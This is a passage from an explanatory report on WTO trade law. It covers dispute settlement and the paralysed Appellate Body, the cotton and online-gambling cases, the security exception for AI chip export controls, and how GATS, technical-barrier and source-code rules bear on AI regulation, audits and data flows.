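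Defenders reply that the agreement has exceptions, which members have since widened. In 2001 members confirmed that a government may license local companies to make a patented medicine without the owner's consent, and the least developed countries do not have to protect drug patents until 2033. They also point to the package as a whole. Campos and colleagues found that the effects on trade tend to be larger where emerging and developing economies are involved. Low- and middle-income economies' share of world trade rose from about 23 percent in 1995 to 45 percent in 2024, although much of that is China. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, says binding rules let small economies defend their rights against large ones on more equal terms.

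This is a reasonable defence of the WTO but a weak one of TRIPS. A country can gain from the package overall and still lose from one part of it. The parts that raised trade did not depend on 20-year drug patents, which were a concession to get rich countries to agree.

### Tariffs since 2025

In April 2025 the United States announced tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from nearly every country, and higher rates for dozens of them. The tariff ceilings in its WTO schedule average about 3.4 percent, so many of the new rates exceeded them. Charging different rates to different members also departs from most-favoured-nation treatment. The American government says its security justifies the tariffs. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of them did not authorise tariffs, and the government turned to other laws. Several governments have also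 offered the United States special terms in return for lower rates, which further weakens the most-favoured-nation rule.

Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's Director-General, said the tariffs had caused the largest disruption to trade rules in 80 years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tariffs cause unprecedented disruption to global trade rules, WTO chief says* (2025). Before the tariffs, about 80 percent of world goods trade took place on most-favoured-nation terms. The WTO's *Global Trade Outlook* (2026) puts the share at 72 percent after a year of fluctuation, and Okonjo-Iweala still gave that figure in October, according to THISDAY's *Okonjo-Iweala* (2026).

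Some of the remaining 28 percent is trade within free trade areas, which the GATT allows, so the fall of eight percentage points is the better measure of the damage. That fall is large relative to the United States' share of world imports, which is only about 13 percent. Even if the United States abandoned most-favoured-nation terms completely, the share of trade on those terms would stay above 65 percent as long as no other country followed. The 72 percent figure therefore mainly shows that other members still apply the rule to one another, and is little evidence of whether the rule can restrain the largest economy.

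Trade has held up better than many people expected, but this is not good evidence that the rules are working. IANS's *Global trade defies tariff shocks, says WTO chief* (2026) quotes Okonjo-Iweala attributing this partly to a surge in AI-related commerce. The WTO estimates that investment in AI accounted for almost half of the growth in goods trade in 2025.

The WTO's 2026 annual report models how world GDP could change by 2050 if the common trade rules weaken further or are strengthened. GDP would be 5.1 percent lower than on the present path if rival blocs replaced the rules, 6.9 percent lower if separate free trade agreements replaced them, and 2.9 percent higher if the rules were stronger. Staiger stressed that these are simulations, not forecasts, and the WTO has an obvious interest in the results.

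## How does the WTO settle disputes, and why did its appeal court stop working?

A tariff ceiling protects exporters only if a government that breaks it faces consequences. On 24 November 2026 Brazil asked for a WTO panel to rule on American tariffs of 25 percent and 12.5 percent on its goods. The United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), but the rules let it delay a panel only once, so Brazil will get one if it asks again. If Brazil then wins, the United States can stop the case by appealing to a court that has had no judges since 2020.

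### From complaint to retaliation

The WTO settles disputes under its *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994), part of the package that every member accepted. The Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit, oversees each case. Only governments can bring a case, so a company has to persuade its own government to file one. *Are Digital Trade Disputes "Trade Disputes"?* (2021) argues that this rule suits digital trade poorly, because digital trade disputes can also set consumers against an internet company, or a company against its own government.

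Suppose a country raises its bicycle tariff to 12 percent, above its 10 percent ceiling, and a country that exports bicycles complains.

| Stage | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | The two governments try to settle in private | 60 days, after which the complainant can ask for a panel |
| Panel request | The Dispute Settlement Body sets up a panel, usually of three people | The second meeting that considers the request, at the latest |
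| Panel ruling | The panel hears both sides and writes a report | Normally 6 months, at most 9 |
| Adoption | The Dispute Settlement Body makes the report binding | 60 days after circulation, unless a party appeals |
| Appeal | Three of the seven Appellate Body members review points of law | Normally 60 days, at most 90 |
| Time to comply | The losing government changes its measure | A "reasonable period", as a guideline no more than 15 months |
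| Compliance review | A panel decides any dispute over whether the change is enough | 90 days |
| Retaliation | The winner withdraws trade benefits, after arbitration if the loser disputes the amount | 30 days after the period to comply ends, or 60 with arbitration |

Even if every stage ran on schedule, the exporting country could wait about two and a half years before it retaliated: two months for consultations, 12 for the panel and appeal, 15 for compliance and two for arbitration. In practice, cases take longer. The Cato Institute (2019) found that many time limits had fallen out of use. The WTO Chairs Programme's *WTO Dispute Settlement Mechanism* (2024) puts the average panel stage at about 11 months and describes this as remarkably fast for an international tribunal.

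### Rulings that the loser cannot block

Under the GATT, a ruling took effect only if members adopted it by consensus, so the losing government could block it. Palmeter and Mavroidis (2012) explain in *Adoption and Implementation of Reports* that the WTO reversed this rule, so members now adopt a report unless there is a consensus against it. Even if 165 of the WTO's 166 members wanted to reject a ruling, the winner could save it by objecting. The same rule applies to setting up panels and authorising retaliation.

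This removed the kind of veto that has often paralysed the UN Security Council, but it also removed a safeguard against new legal interpretations that a government had never accepted. During the negotiations, the European Economic Community conceded that a veto made the losing party a judge in its own case, but thought it equally illogical to stop a government from blocking such an interpretation. The United States later made much the same complaint.

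### What retaliation deters

The winning country may withdraw trade benefits only up to a level "equivalent" to the harm, and only after the compliance period ends. Suppose the bicycle tariff costs foreign manufacturers $100 million a year. If the government removes it on the last permitted day, 29 months after the complaint, those manufacturers have lost about $240 million and their country gets no compensation. If the government keeps the tariff, their country can withdraw $100 million of trade benefits a year from then on, but it still gets nothing for the earlier losses.

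A government that wants to protect an industry for two years, perhaps until an election, therefore has little to fear. President George W. Bush imposed tariffs on steel in March 2002 and lifted them in December 2003, after the Appellate Body had ruled against them and the European Union had threatened tariffs on $2.2 billion of American goods. The threat worked, but by then the steel industry had been protected for about 20 months.

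Retaliation is better at ending long breaches, because the winner can target goods from politically important regions of the losing country, and producers there then press their government to comply. It also harms the country that uses it by making imports more expensive for its consumers. Because retaliation is limited to the harm the breach causes, a government that values the breach enough can continue it and accept the retaliation. Some trade lawyers consider this useful, since the government can break one promise without abandoning the rest.

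### Twelve years over cotton

Brazil began its case against American cotton subsidies in 2002, arguing that they pushed down the world price. It won, and in 2005 the United States changed some of its programmes. A compliance panel ruled in December 2007 that the changes were not enough, and the Appellate Body agreed in June 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Brazil's WTO Case Against the U.S. Cotton Program*.

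Brazil asked to impose $2.68 billion in retaliation. In August 2009 the arbitrators allowed it $147.3 million a year for the cotton payments, plus a variable amount for GSM-102, a programme that guarantees loans to foreign buyers of American farm goods. IISD's *WTO gives Brazil the green light to retaliate against U.S. cotton subsidies* puts the variable amount at $147.4 million on 2006 figures, which makes the total $294.7 million, about 11 percent of what Brazil had requested.

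The variable part grew with the programme, and Brazil calculated that it could impose $829.3 million in retaliation in 2010. The Congressional Research Service reports that Brazil planned duties of up to 100 percent on $561 million of American goods. It would apply the other $268.3 million outside goods trade, mostly by suspending American copyrights and patents. The arbitrators allowed this cross-retaliation only within limits. McGivern (2009), a trade lawyer, expected those limits to make cross-retaliation much harder for other winning countries to use.

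Brazil never carried out the threat. In 2010 the United States agreed to make regular payments to a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, which totaled nearly $500 million, according to the National Cotton Council's *NCC Believes Brazil WTO Case Resolved*. In October 2014 the United States agreed to pay a final $300 million, under USTR's *Memorandum of Understanding Related to the Cotton Dispute*. In return, Brazil ended the case and gave up its right to retaliate. It also promised not to challenge American cotton support while the farm law then in force lasted, according to The Hagstrom Report's *U.S. groups praise Brazil cotton case resolution*.

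American taxpayers thus paid about $800 million to Brazilian cotton growers, largely so that the United States could change its subsidies slowly. The 2014 farm law reduced price-linked support for cotton, but Congress made cotton eligible for it again in 2018. Benin and Chad, which also grow cotton, had no right to a share of the money, although they had taken part in the case as third parties, according to USTR's *Subsidies on Upland Cotton*.

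### Who complies, and who can afford to complain?

Most losing governments eventually comply with WTO rulings. William Davey, the first director of the WTO's legal division, found that governments had successfully implemented rulings in about 83 percent of cases over the first decade. Bruce Wilson, a later director, reviewed the rulings up to early 2007 and found that losing members had nearly always promised to comply and had mostly done so.

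These figures reveal little about delay, and some cases stay open for decades. EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026) shows that the United States still reports to the WTO on a copyright case it lost to the European Union in 2000. Compliance rates since 2019 would also be misleading if they counted only adopted rulings, because the governments least willing to comply can now block adoption by appealing.

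Large economies use the system most. The European Union was a party to 212 cases between 1995 and 2026, about a third of the total, according to the European Parliament's *The European Union and the World Trade Organization*. Poorer countries get some help. In a case against a rich country, a developing country can insist on a panellist from the developing world, and the WTO's staff must provide a legal expert on request. A separate centre in Geneva has offered subsidised legal advice since 2001. In 2004 Bangladesh became the first least developed country to bring a case. It challenged Indian duties on its batteries, and India withdrew the duties.

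Small economies find it harder to enforce a ruling. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against the United States over online gambling, but it has never got the restrictions lifted. If a country with fewer than 100,000 people shuts out American goods, American exporters will hardly notice, while its own shoppers will pay more. Small economies therefore care about cross-retaliation, which means retaliating in a different area from the dispute, such as by suspending copyright protection. Copying an American film costs them nothing, and its owner may well complain to Washington.

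### How the United States emptied the court

The WTO's negotiators removed a losing government's power to block a ruling, but they still let any government block the appointment of an appeal judge. Appellate Body members serve four-year terms, and appointing or reappointing one requires an ordinary consensus, which a single government can prevent by objecting.

The Obama administration refused to support a second term for one Appellate Body member in 2011 and blocked another's reappointment in 2016. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. By December 2019 only three members remained, and two of their terms ended that month (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, *Arbitration in the WTO*, 2020). Three members must hear each appeal, so the court could no longer hear new cases. The Biden administration continued to block appointments.

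The main American objection is that the Appellate Body created obligations that governments had never agreed to, although its rulings "cannot add to or diminish" members' rights. One example is the dispute over *zeroing*, a way of calculating whether a foreign company sells below its normal price. Suppose a company charges $100 a tonne for steel at home and exports one tonne at $90 and another at $110. On average it is not underpricing. American officials counted the difference on the $110 sale as zero instead of minus $10, and so found $10 of underpricing on $200 of sales, or 5 percent. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against this method. The United States argued that the agreement did not forbid it, and several panels agreed, but the Appellate Body overruled them.

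The United States also complained that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline, reconsidered facts and treated its earlier decisions as binding precedent. In late 2026 it cited 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019, according to the WTO. Kanth (2025) reports in *US blocks Appellate Body appointments, highlighting its sovereignty* that the United States has also said it will protect its sovereignty.

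The complaint about deadlines is well founded, because under the text appeals may "in no case" take more than 90 days. The complaint about new obligations is harder to judge, because governments had left parts of the agreements vague and a court has to choose some reading. Members could have overruled a bad reading by a three-quarters vote, but they never did. Even if the Appellate Body was wrong about zeroing, blocking appointments to it also deprived every other member of a final ruling on unrelated matters.

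In November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO begin filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused. A ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March ended without a timetable for reform, according to BusinessEurope's *14th WTO Ministerial fails to deliver key business priorities* (2026). Members have since discussed making panel reports final, which would solve the problem by eliminating appeals.

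### Appeals into the void

An appeal to an empty court stalls a case because Article 16.4 bars members from considering the panel's report for adoption "until after completion of the appeal". Without judges the appeal cannot finish, so the ruling never becomes binding and the winner never gets permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. In effect, it restores the veto that losing governments had under the GATT. The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) records unfinished appeals in 25 disputes at the end of 2022.

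The United States also uses this option. On 30 January 2026, a panel ruled in China's favour that tax credits for American-made content in the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 climate and energy law, broke WTO rules. The United States appealed in February, at a meeting where it also blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*, writes that some of the governments calling loudest for limits on other countries' subsidies have shown that they will ignore rulings on their own subsidies. The European Union condemns such appeals but filed one in November 2025 in a dispute over Indonesian steel, although it had asked Indonesia to accept arbitration instead.

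The threat of an appeal also affects cases where nobody appeals. In April 2023 a panel ruled against India's tariffs on certain technology goods from Taiwan. The two sides then repeatedly asked for more time to negotiate, most recently until 27 October 2026, according to Third World Network. If the winner insists on adoption of the ruling, the loser can appeal, so the winner has a reason to keep negotiating.

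Panels still work, and some of their rulings still take effect. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* finds that panels treat the Appellate Body's past decisions as implicitly authoritative. In 2026 Indonesia, which had won a dispute over palm oil against the European Union, asked for permission to retaliate. EEAS's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026) records the European Union's reply that it has already complied.

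### A substitute court for 62 members

In 2020 the European Union and a group of other members set up a replacement for the appeal court, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). The WTO's rules already allowed two governments to settle a dispute by arbitration if both agreed, and MPIA members agree in advance to use this for appeals. Each appeal goes to arbitrators chosen at random from a pool of ten. Their award binds both sides without a vote, and the usual rules on compliance and retaliation apply. *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* (Pauwelyn, 2023) analyses the first award, from December 2022, in a dispute between the European Union and Colombia over frozen fries.

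Cambodia joined the MPIA in September 2026, bringing the membership to 62 and the members' share of world trade to 60.4 percent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). China, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Brazil are also members. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) does not list the United States, India, Indonesia or South Korea as participants.

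The MPIA shows that willing governments can rebuild a court without the member that closed it, but it covers only disputes in which both sides are members. Brazil, for example, cannot use it against the United States, which has not joined. The 60.4 percent figure overstates the arrangement's reach because it includes members' trade with non-members.

### Who decides what security requires?

The GATT's security exception covers action that a member "considers necessary", but only if it relates to fissionable materials, such as uranium; relates to arms or to supplies for a military establishment; or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". For decades governments avoided asking for a ruling on who decides whether these conditions are met.

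The first ruling came in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Central Asia, and Ukraine complained. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review a security measure, and the United States, as a third party, also argued that each member judges such measures for itself.

The panel disagreed. It held that a panel can decide, as a matter of fact, whether there is a war or emergency. It described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability around a state. A member mainly defines its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and the measure must have at least a plausible connection to those interests. Russia won on this test because its conflict with Ukraine since 2014 was clearly an emergency.

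| Ruling | Measure | Emergency? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) | Limits on Ukrainian goods in transit | Yes | Russia won, and members adopted the report |
| *Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights* (2020) | Measures against a Qatari broadcaster, and failure to prosecute a pirate of its channels | Yes | The exception covered the first but not the second; Saudi Arabia appealed into the void |
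| *US – Steel and Aluminium Products* (2022) | Tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium | No | The United States lost and appealed into the void |
| *US – Origin Marking* (2022) | A requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as made in China | No | The United States lost and appealed into the void |

In the Saudi case, the panel accepted that cutting contact with Qatari citizens served Saudi security, but did not see how tolerating piracy did so. The steel panels accepted that the world had too much steel-making capacity but did not consider this an emergency in international relations. The United States rejected those rulings and said it would not let the WTO second-guess its security decisions.

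Both sides have reasonable concerns. If governments alone decide, they can call any tariff a security measure, and the tariff ceilings mean little. If panels decide, three trade specialists may have to judge a threat without seeing evidence that the government cannot share. The 2019 test is a sensible compromise, because it leaves most of the judgement to governments and excludes only implausible claims. But the test does not restrain the government that most objects to it, because that government also closed the appeal court.

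### Chips as security goods

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them to China, citing military uses. Article XI of the GATT forbids most export bans, so these controls are probably lawful only under an exception. China filed a WTO complaint in December 2022. South Korea had brought a similar case after Japan tightened controls on chip-making chemicals in 2019, but withdrew it in 2023 when relations improved.

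None of the three grounds fits AI chips easily. The chips are not fissionable material. They might count as military supplies, because that clause covers goods that reach a military establishment "indirectly", but the same chips also run chatbots and drug research. The rulings so far have all depended on the emergency clause. In *US – Origin Marking*, the panel interpreted an emergency as a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between states. Two rivals that still trade hundreds of billions of dollars of goods a year may not meet that standard.

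A panel could therefore rule against the chip controls, and the United States could block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. AI that a company provides over the internet is more likely to count as a service, and the GATS has a similar security exception. In practice, a government that calls chips or AI models a security matter faces little risk of authorised retaliation, whether it is responding to a real military danger or protecting its own industry.

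The exception would also matter to an AI treaty that required its parties to withhold chips from non-members, as nuclear suppliers withhold reactors from countries that refuse inspection. Nuclear suppliers can rely on a clause that names fissionable materials, but the AI treaty's parties would have to argue that chips fit one of the other grounds or persuade the WTO's members to grant a waiver.

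## What do trade rules already require of data and AI regulation?

No WTO agreement mentions AI, but several already limit how governments can regulate it. Companies usually sell AI as an online service, so the most relevant agreement is the GATS, which applies to any government measure "affecting trade in services". As of September 2025, no government had brought a WTO case about an AI regulation, according to the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025*. Older cases about online gambling and digital music show how such a case might go.

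### What each country has promised

The GATS distinguishes four ways, or *modes*, of supplying a service to a foreign customer.

| Mode | How it works | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cross-border supply | Only the service crosses the border | A hospital in Kenya sends scans to an AI system in Japan |
| 2. Consumption abroad | The customer travels | A tourist uses a local AI guide in Rome |
| 3. Commercial presence | The supplier sets up a local business | An AI company opens a foreign subsidiary |
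| 4. Presence of people | The supplier's staff travel | An engineer flies in to install an AI system |

Some duties apply to nearly all services, such as the duties to publish rules and to give suppliers from every WTO member most-favoured-nation treatment. Two stronger duties, market access and national treatment, apply only to services that a member has listed in its *schedule of commitments*. Market access rules out measures such as a cap on the number of suppliers. The schedule has a separate entry for each mode. "None" means that the country has no restrictions, while "Unbound" means that it has promised nothing.

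Of the 141 schedules of services commitments, counting the European Union's as one, 84 include computer services and 53 cover that whole sector, according to the WTO's November 2024 report *Trading with Intelligence*. About two-thirds of the commitments on computer services put no limits on cross-border supply. Commitments are rarer across the wider group of services that use AI intensively, where more than half of WTO members have made none.

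The GATS has no specific rule on moving data between countries, but it can still apply to laws that restrict data. Suppose a data-localisation law covers banks' customer records. If the country's schedule says "None" for cross-border data processing, the governments of foreign cloud companies can complain that it has broken its promise. An annex to the GATS also requires members to let suppliers of listed services use public telecommunications networks to send information across borders. (Some newer trade agreements guarantee data flows directly.)

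### Antigua's case against the United States

In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda complained that American laws stopped its online gambling companies from taking bets from people in the United States. In the American schedule, the entry for the cross-border supply of "other recreational services (except sporting)" was "None". The WTO's *United States – Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* (2005) records Antigua's argument that this category included gambling. American officials maintained that they had never intended to open the gambling market, and repeated this in USTR's *U.S. Oral Statement* (2007).

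The Appellate Body found that the United States' commitment covered gambling, even if the United States had not intended it to, because the classification that negotiators had used to draw up their schedules put gambling under other recreational services. The panel had also found that a commitment on cross-border supply covers every means of delivery, including the internet. The United States argued that its laws did not set a maximum number of suppliers, but the Appellate Body held that a ban sets that maximum at zero.

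The United States also relied on Article XIV of the GATS, which permits measures "necessary to protect public morals or to maintain public order". It argued that remote gambling attracts organised crime, money launderers and children. The panel rejected this defence because the United States had not first held talks with Antigua about a less restrictive solution. The Appellate Body disagreed because talks might not have produced one, and it accepted that the three federal laws in the case were necessary.

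The defence failed because of US law on horse-race betting. Article XIV, like Article XX of the GATT, does not excuse arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. InternetNews' *Antigua Takes Upper Gambling Hand Over U.S.* reports that Congress changed the Interstate Horseracing Act in 2000 to cover bets placed across state lines by telephone or over the internet. The United States said its criminal laws still prohibited such bets, but it could not show that it treated American and foreign betting companies alike.

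The United States could have complied by stopping American companies from taking these bets or by letting foreign companies take them too. It did neither, and in 2007 a compliance panel ruled against it. The United States then started to withdraw its gambling commitment, which the GATS allows if the member negotiates compensation with affected countries.

According to ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute*, Antigua asked to impose $3.443 billion a year in retaliation, based on a consultant's estimate of its lost gambling revenue. In December 2007 the arbitrators allowed $21 million. They assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only remote betting on horses, so they excluded Antigua's losses on other gambling. They also allowed cross-retaliation, so Antigua could suspend American intellectual property rights.

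WTO members authorised the retaliation on 28 January 2013, according to Raja's *DSB authorizes Antigua sanctions in US gambling dispute*. Antigua has threatened to use it, but Jamaica Observer's *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute* (2025) shows that the two governments still had not settled twelve years later.

Antigua won, but the ruling still lets a government ban an online service completely, even in a market it has promised to open. The government must have a serious reason and hold its own companies to the same ban.

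### Old promises and new technology

In *China – Publications*, a case brought by the United States, China argued that the commitment on "sound recording distribution services" it made when it joined the WTO in 2001 covered only CDs and other physical recordings. In 2009 the Appellate Body ruled that the commitment also covered music sent over the internet, finding the terms in China's schedule "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time".

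In *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, Anupam Chander applies the same reasoning to AI. He argues that a country's promise to admit insurance decisions made abroad should also cover decisions made by an AI. This keeps the schedules from becoming obsolete, but it also means governments may have opened their markets to AI services that nobody had imagined when they signed.

China also lost its public morals defense. It let only certain state-owned companies import publications, and argued that it needed those companies to screen the content. The United States did not dispute China's right to screen publications but suggested that the government do it directly. China could not show that this was impractical, so the Appellate Body found the restriction on importers unnecessary.

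### A chatbot without a safety audit

Suppose a country bars a foreign company's chatbot because it has not passed a safety audit. The audit tests whether the chatbot helps users make weapons and whether it reveals personal data. The company's government challenges the ban before a WTO panel.

The panel would start with the country's schedule. If the schedule lists data processing with "None" for cross-border supply, a general-purpose chatbot is probably covered. More specialised AI is harder to classify, such as Chander's example of a phone app that checks photographs for skin cancer. Each service belongs in only one category, normally the most specific one, so the app is probably a medical service. A commitment on data processing would then not protect it. The same AI model might have guaranteed access to a market for summarising documents but not for diagnosing patients.

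The panel would then have to decide whether the audit rule limits market access or is an ordinary quality requirement. The GATS lets governments set technical standards and licensing conditions for listed services, if the governments administer them reasonably and impartially. An audit open to any company looks like one of these. But if the country has not approved any auditors, no chatbot can pass, and the rule works much like the American gambling ban.

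The audit rule could also violate national treatment. Suppose it applies only to chatbots with more than ten million users, and every domestic chatbot has fewer. The rule doesn't mention nationality, but only foreign companies have to pay for audits. Chander warns that governments could use size thresholds this way. The panel would have to decide whether the foreign and domestic chatbots are "like" services, which depends mainly on whether they compete with each other. The country could argue that a larger chatbot poses different risks, but WTO rulings give little guidance on how much such differences count.

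If the country has broken its promises, it can still rely on the exceptions. The public-order exception requires a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. A chatbot that helps people make weapons could well meet that standard. The privacy exception covers measures a government needs to enforce its privacy laws, as long as those laws are consistent with the GATS. The country would have to identify such a law and show how the audit helps enforce it.

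Both exceptions include a *necessity test*. The panel weighs how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it and how much the measure restricts trade. It then considers any alternatives the complaining government proposes. To show that the measure is unnecessary, an alternative must restrict trade less, give the regulating country the level of protection it wants and be feasible for that country.

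The complaining government might suggest accepting an audit that its own AI safety institute has carried out. If that audit included the same tests, the country would struggle to justify repeating them. If it left out the weapons tests, the alternative would fail because it would protect the country less well. Chander discusses a similar problem with a ban on automated insurance decisions. Germany allows such decisions but requires insurers to offer a human review when they refuse a request, so a country that banned them would have to explain why such a review would not be enough.

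Even if the audit is necessary, the country must apply the rule even-handedly. If the regulator knowingly lets a domestic company run an unaudited chatbot, the country could lose for the same reason the United States did.

A genuine safety audit applied to everyone would probably survive this process. An AI treaty that required its parties to bar AI services from non-members would be harder to defend, because it would conflict with most-favoured-nation treatment and probably need one of the exceptions. In either case, the losing government could still appeal to the non-functioning Appellate Body or invoke the security exception.

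### Technical standards for AI products

Some AI is sold as part of goods such as cars, toys and industrial robots. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers mandatory regulations for goods, voluntary standards and the procedures for checking that goods meet them.

WTO members must notify one another of many draft regulations so that others can comment before the text is final. The European Union notified its draft AI Act in 2021. Members discussed it in the Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) committee from March 2022 to June 2023, and their concerns included how the act defined an AI system and whether regulators could demand source code. In April 2024 Kenya became the first developing country to notify an AI-specific measure, a code of practice.

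Since 1995 governments have notified about 56,000 measures to the committee and raised concerns about roughly 830 of them, according to the WTO. Only 11 disputes over such measures have reached a ruling. The WTO sees this as evidence that early discussion prevents disputes. Early discussion probably helps, but many of the 56,000 measures would not have caused a dispute anyway.

The agreement also requires governments to base their regulations on international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate goal. If a regulation follows such a standard, WTO panels presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. This gives the bodies that write the standards considerable influence. Two of the main ones, ISO and IEC, have a joint AI committee that had published 31 standards by August 2024 and was working on 36 more (da Fonseca Azevedo 2024, *Navigating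 the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*). Developing countries supply only 38 percent of the participants in ISO and IEC's work on AI, although more than 70 percent of WTO members are low- or middle-income economies.

The TBT Agreement also requires every mandatory regulation to be no more trade-restrictive than necessary to achieve its goal. Under the GATS, the necessity test in the chatbot example applies only if a country has broken a commitment and needs an exception.

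The TBT Agreement applies only to goods, so it is unclear whether it covers software on its own. Since 1998, WTO members have been unable to agree whether software delivered over the internet is a good or a service. Da Fonseca Azevedo lists how AI fits into the agreement as an unresolved problem. The European Union's notification of the AI Act doesn't settle the question, because the Act covers AI inside products as well as standalone systems.

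If an online chatbot is only a service, the weaker GATS rules on transparency apply. They impose no general duty to notify draft regulations, and WTO members discuss services regulations much less than those on goods. According to the WTO, by 2025 members had raised six concerns about the digital economy in its services council and 71 in other committees about AI-related goods, such as chips and the metals used to make them. A safety rule for an AI-controlled robot may therefore get more international scrutiny than a rule for the most capable chatbot.

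### Can an auditor see the source code?

Some regional trade agreements forbid governments from demanding *source code*, the instructions that programmers write to make software. The WTO counts such clauses in about 7 percent of trade agreements. Software companies wanted them because a government that obtains the code could pass it to local competitors.

The CPTPP, a trade agreement among mostly Pacific countries, has one of these clauses. It bars governments from requiring a company from another member country to hand over the source code of mass-market software as a condition of selling it. The clause does not protect software used for critical infrastructure. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) also protects algorithms expressed in source code.

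Critics worry that these clauses will hinder AI audits. An auditor who can only ask a system questions may miss a bias or hidden behaviour that would be visible in the code. In November 2021 New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the government, found that the CPTPP clause breached the country's founding treaty with the Māori. Māori technology experts had argued that algorithms or their training data could contain biased assumptions. New Zealand has since left source-code clauses out of its trade agreements, according to the WTO's 2024 report.

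Defenders reply that the clauses have exceptions for regulators. The USMCA lets a regulator or court demand code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", as long as the code is protected from unauthorised disclosure. The CPTPP clause has no equivalent, although it lets governments require changes to code so that software complies with the law. Governments can also use the CPTPP's general exceptions, which come from the GATS.

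The USMCA exception would clearly help a regulator investigating a chatbot after an accident. It is less clear that a routine audit of every new model counts as a "specific" inspection. The clauses also fit AI poorly, because a model's behaviour depends heavily on its weights, which no programmer wrote. A regulator could argue that a ban on demanding source code does not protect the weights. Many safety tests need neither code nor weights, so the clauses would not prevent all auditing. They could hinder inspectors who need to look inside a system, unless an AI treaty or a revised trade agreement expressly allowed this.

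### What role does the WTO see for itself?

In its 2024 report, the WTO presents itself mainly as a place where governments can compare AI regulations early and avoid needless differences. Its simulations suggest that AI could add almost 14 percentage points to the growth of world trade by 2040 if every region adopts it and productivity rises quickly, or just under 7 points if adoption is uneven and productivity grows more slowly. Some academics the WTO surveyed wanted a working group or committee on AI and trade. Others thought AI was ready for discussion at the WTO but not yet for a treaty.

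The 2025 report encourages members to make more commitments on AI services and identifies gaps in the existing rules. For example, the WTO's agreement on subsidies covers only goods, so it can apply when a government subsidises chip production but not when it subsidises an AI service. The report leaves much of the work on AI safety to other bodies, such as national AI safety institutes.

Susan Aaronson, a trade scholar at George Washington University who commented on a draft of the 2024 report, recommends that the WTO study the markets that supply AI with data. She suggests that it use its regular reviews of members' trade policies and work with civil society groups that understand competition and data governance. Recent reviews of China, Canada, Japan and the European Union have covered AI, so the WTO could probably start without negotiating a new agreement.

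## Why is there no global rule on cross-border data flows?

WTO members have never agreed on a general duty to let data cross borders. The GATS limits data-localisation laws only in services that a country has listed in its commitments. For 28 years, members also promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, but this e-commerce moratorium did not stop governments from banning transfers, and it lapsed in March 2026.

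### The moratorium and its missing definition

On 20 May 1998, WTO ministers agreed to "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions". Few companies sold digital products across borders then, so the promise cost governments very little. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) describes it as politically significant but unenforceable, because no member could bring a WTO case over a breach. Ministers also had to renew it, usually every two years. It lapsed briefly after conferences in 1999 and 2003 collapsed over other matters.

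Ministers never defined "electronic transmissions". Suppose someone pays $10 to download a foreign film. India and South Africa argued that the moratorium protected only the signal, so a government could still charge duty on the $10. Japan, Australia and others thought it covered the film as well, since the signal alone is worth almost nothing.

Indonesia created a tariff category for downloaded software and other digital goods in 2018, but set the rate at zero. No WTO member charged a duty while the moratorium lasted. Jose thinks this was probably due more to practical problems than to the moratorium itself, because customs officers would have to work out where a download came from, what it was worth and when it was imported.

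The revenue in dispute was modest for most countries, though estimates vary. In 2019 Rashmi Banga, an economist at UNCTAD, estimated that developing countries could lose about $10 billion a year. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, later estimated the average loss at around 0.1 percent of government revenue. Both estimates could be roughly right, because $10 billion is a small share of what all developing countries collect.

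These estimates depend heavily on the tariff rate used. If a country imports $100 million of downloads, a duty at its WTO ceiling of 30 percent would raise $30 million, while a duty at the 5 percent it charges on similar goods would raise $5 million. Banga's $10 billion estimate assumes the ceiling rates. Both calculations also assume that people would buy just as much after the price rose.

Opponents of customs duties recommend taxing consumption instead, which treats domestic and foreign sellers alike. But many developing countries have weak tax systems and find duties easier to collect. Some governments have tried to tax the revenue of large digital companies directly, and the United States has responded by imposing or threatening trade measures.

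### Two years or four?

By 2022 India, Indonesia, South Africa and others were threatening to block renewal of the moratorium. In 2024 ministers agreed that it would expire at their next conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first. That conference took place in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in the last week of March.

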